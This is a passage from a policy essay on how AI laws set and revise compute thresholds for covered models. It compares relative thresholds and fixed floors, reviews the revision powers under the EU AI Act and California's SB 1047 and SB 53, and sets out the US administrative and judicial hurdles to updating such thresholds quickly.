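A threshold that moves with the leading models can keep the number of covered models steady while the number of dangerous models outside it grows. A city that inspects only its fifteen dirtiest restaurants each year has the same problem. If every kitchen gets dirtier, the sixteenth may be worse than the dirtiest used to be, and still nobody will inspect it.

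Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on where the risk comes from. A model that falls behind is as risky as before if the risk comes partly from the absolute amount of compute, but it may become less risky if the risk comes from being ahead of everyone else.

A threshold that moves with the leading models probably makes more sense for hacking than for biological weapons. A model far ahead of the others might find software flaws that nobody else knows about, but two years later defenders may have used similar models to fix many of them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become much safer because a better one exists.

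A moving threshold also doesn't help with strong models that take little compute to train. If the leading models take about 10^27 operations, as Sacks said, the one-tenth rule gives a threshold of 10^26, the same as California's, so it would miss the same Claude models that McCandlish described. If they take 5 × 10^27, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26 and would miss even more. A relative definition based on performance could include these models, but it would lose the precision of a compute count.

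Lawmakers could add a fixed floor and cover every model at or above it, however far the model falls behind the leading ones. In the earlier example, a floor of 10^26 operations would keep the model covered in the third period.

| Period | One-tenth rule alone | With a floor of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Second | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Third | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

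With this floor, however, the law would cover every model trained with at least 10^26 operations, so the number of covered models would grow just as it does under a fixed threshold. A law can't keep that number constant if no model above a certain size ever leaves its scope. It could require audits for models near the frontier and only incident reports for the rest. The floor could also be a test for a dangerous ability instead of a number of operations, which would fit the law's purpose better but be harder to apply.

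### Revising a fixed number on a schedule

A government could instead set a fixed threshold and review it regularly. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and officials could consider factors besides the size of the largest training run when they changed it.

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents EU governments, can block. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three.

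The threshold is a precise number, but the standard for revising it is relative, and officials could reasonably disagree about when a threshold has stopped reflecting "the state of the art." Under the Act, they need to make that vague comparison only occasionally, when they consider revising the threshold, and not in most decisions about particular models.

California considered giving officials a similar power. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency, and the agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation by 1 January 2027 and each year after. *Legal Considerations* points out that the agency could have changed only the compute thresholds. The $100 million cost requirement was in the statute, so changing it would have required a new law. If the agency had done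 nothing, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

Early drafts of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the removal of that power among changes meant to address opponents' concerns. In its place, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature.

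| Law | Who can change the threshold | Had anyone used the power by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Apparently not |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | No |
| SB 1047 | A state agency | No, because the governor vetoed the bill |

The EU has been slow to update its threshold even though it seems to have known about the problem. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief EU governments in September 2025 on plans to update it. The following February, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't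 committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. No delegated act appears to have followed by December.

Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how well rules can adapt while staying legally predictable. A company that planned a training run around 10^25 could fairly complain if the threshold were lowered halfway through. If the Commission raised the threshold instead, it might release models from duties it was just starting to enforce.

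California's first recommendations weren't due until 1 January 2027. The department had accepted public comments until June 2026, and that August the state's register of agency reports still listed no report under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if the legislature responded promptly and passed a new definition in September 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs would by then be four times as big as when the recommendation was made. A change in California wouldn't by itself change the separate statutes in New York and Illinois.

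Maldonado prefers a federal solution, in which Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with companies on testing AI, to develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. She hopes this would identify both the current technological frontier and the greatest future risks. But the models at the frontier and the models that pose the greatest risks could be different. If a model that can help with weapons fell far behind the frontier, a definition based on that ability would still cover it, but one based on the frontier would not.

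### Obstacles to quick changes in the United States

If Congress gave a federal agency the power to revise a threshold, the agency usually couldn't do so quickly. It would normally have to publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days for the rule to take effect. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the step from proposal to final rule takes several months to several years. For economically important rules, White House review typically adds several more months. If the whole process took two years, the largest training runs could grow sixteenfold in that time.

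Agencies can skip some steps when they have "good cause". In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. But an agency that relied on this exception every year would have trouble explaining why it couldn't have started earlier. Public comments are also useful, because developers know things about training that officials don't.

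Courts can cause further delay. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in an energy law included motors of up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's interpretation as reasonable.

Courts followed that approach, known as *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court hearing the motor case today would itself choose the better of the two interpretations, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term. An agency that had to decide which AI models were "frontier" could face the same kind of lawsuit.

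Congress can avoid much of this risk by explicitly telling the agency to define the term and update it. But Congress would also have to decide how much freedom to give the agency. An agency that could change only the number of operations couldn't respond if a new kind of AI needed very little training compute. If the agency could choose any measure, opponents could challenge its choice under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for an agency to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test. A court might hold that even a broad instruction to update the "technical conditions" didn't clearly allow such a large change.

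A relative threshold has an advantage here because Congress could write the one-tenth rule into the statute and have the agency publish the result each year, much as the government already adjusts the notification threshold in merger law. A company might dispute the agency's figure for the largest run, but it would have a harder time arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers by dividing that figure by ten. However, the formula would keep raising the threshold as the largest run grew, even if compute had become a poor guide to what models could do, and replacing it would take another act of Congress.
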